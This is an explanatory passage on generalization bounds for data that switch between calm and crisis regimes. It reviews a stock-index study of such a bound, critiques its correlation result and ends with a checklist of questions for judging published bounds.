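Some streams do not drift steadily but move between a few recurring states. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies two, "calm" and "crisis". If crises make up a share $\pi$ of the training data and a share $\pi'$ of the future, and the model's risks in the two states are $R_{\text{calm}}$ and $R_{\text{crisis}}$, then

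$$R_{\text{future}}(h) - R_{\text{train}}(h) = (\pi'-\pi)\,\big(R_{\text{crisis}}(h)-R_{\text{calm}}(h)\big).$$

For example, if a model errs on 30% of calm days and 50% of crisis days, and the share of crisis days rises from 10% to 40%, its risk rises by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. The 0.3 is the rise in the share of crisis days, which depends only on the environment. The 0.2 is the difference between the model's two error rates. Poudel bounds this difference for the whole class with the unlabelled version of discrepancy, plus a term that is zero if a single predictor is always right in both states.

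If the training data contain no crisis, some excess risk is unavoidable however long the calm record is, because the calm data are compatible with different kinds of crisis and no predictor suits them all. The same argument applies to the two streams that agree up to step $T$.

Poudel tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, using a statistical model to label the more volatile days as crises. Poudel trained five types of predictor on eight years of data, then used them to forecast whether each index would rise or fall on each day of the next two years. Over 84 such periods, the penalty $|\pi'-\pi|$ times the estimated discrepancy had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the gap. But this calculation uses the share of crisis days in the two test years, which nobody knows in advance. When Poudel estimated the penalty from the training data alone, the correlation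 was 0.084, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Much of the 0.729 correlation comes from how the two quantities were calculated. Poudel computed the gap from the formula above, so the penalty and the gap share the factor $|\pi'-\pi|$. The penalty's other factor, the estimated discrepancy, hardly varied ($0.93 \pm 0.02$). The test does show that differences in the model's sensitivity to crises were not large enough to mask the effect of the shared factor.

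The low figure also needs care, because the training-only penalty replaces the future crisis share with the estimated chance that a calm day is followed by a crisis day. That chance is a sensible forecast for tomorrow but a poor one for the share of crisis days over two years. Using the long-run crisis share estimated from the training data would not help, because it is roughly the share in the training data itself, so the predicted mismatch would always be close to zero. A better forecast would need information about when the next crisis will come, and eight years of prices contain few changes of regime to learn from.

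### Questions to put to a published bound

1. **Which error does it limit?** It may be the risk at the next step, the average risk since deployment, the average over past contexts or the excess risk. It may also hold for one fixed model or for whichever model the learner picks.

2. **What does it assume about the future?** The assumption may be a limit on change per step, a fixed set of regimes or no change at all. If a theorem allows any kind of change and has no drift term, the quantity it bounds is probably an average over the past.

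3. **Which constants does it contain?** Put in the actual $d$, $m$ and $\delta$, and compare the result with what a coin toss or a constant prediction would achieve. If the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, it can show how the error scales but cannot certify a particular learner.

4. **Is the drift term known, estimated or assumed?** If it is known, check that it was known before the predictions and not worked out afterwards, as in the stock-index study. If it is estimated, ask which data stood in for the future and whether the bound includes the error of the estimate. If it is assumed, repeat the calculation with a faster rate. In the frozen-model test with 530 examples, a drift rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0001 raises the margin from 0.08 to 0.32.
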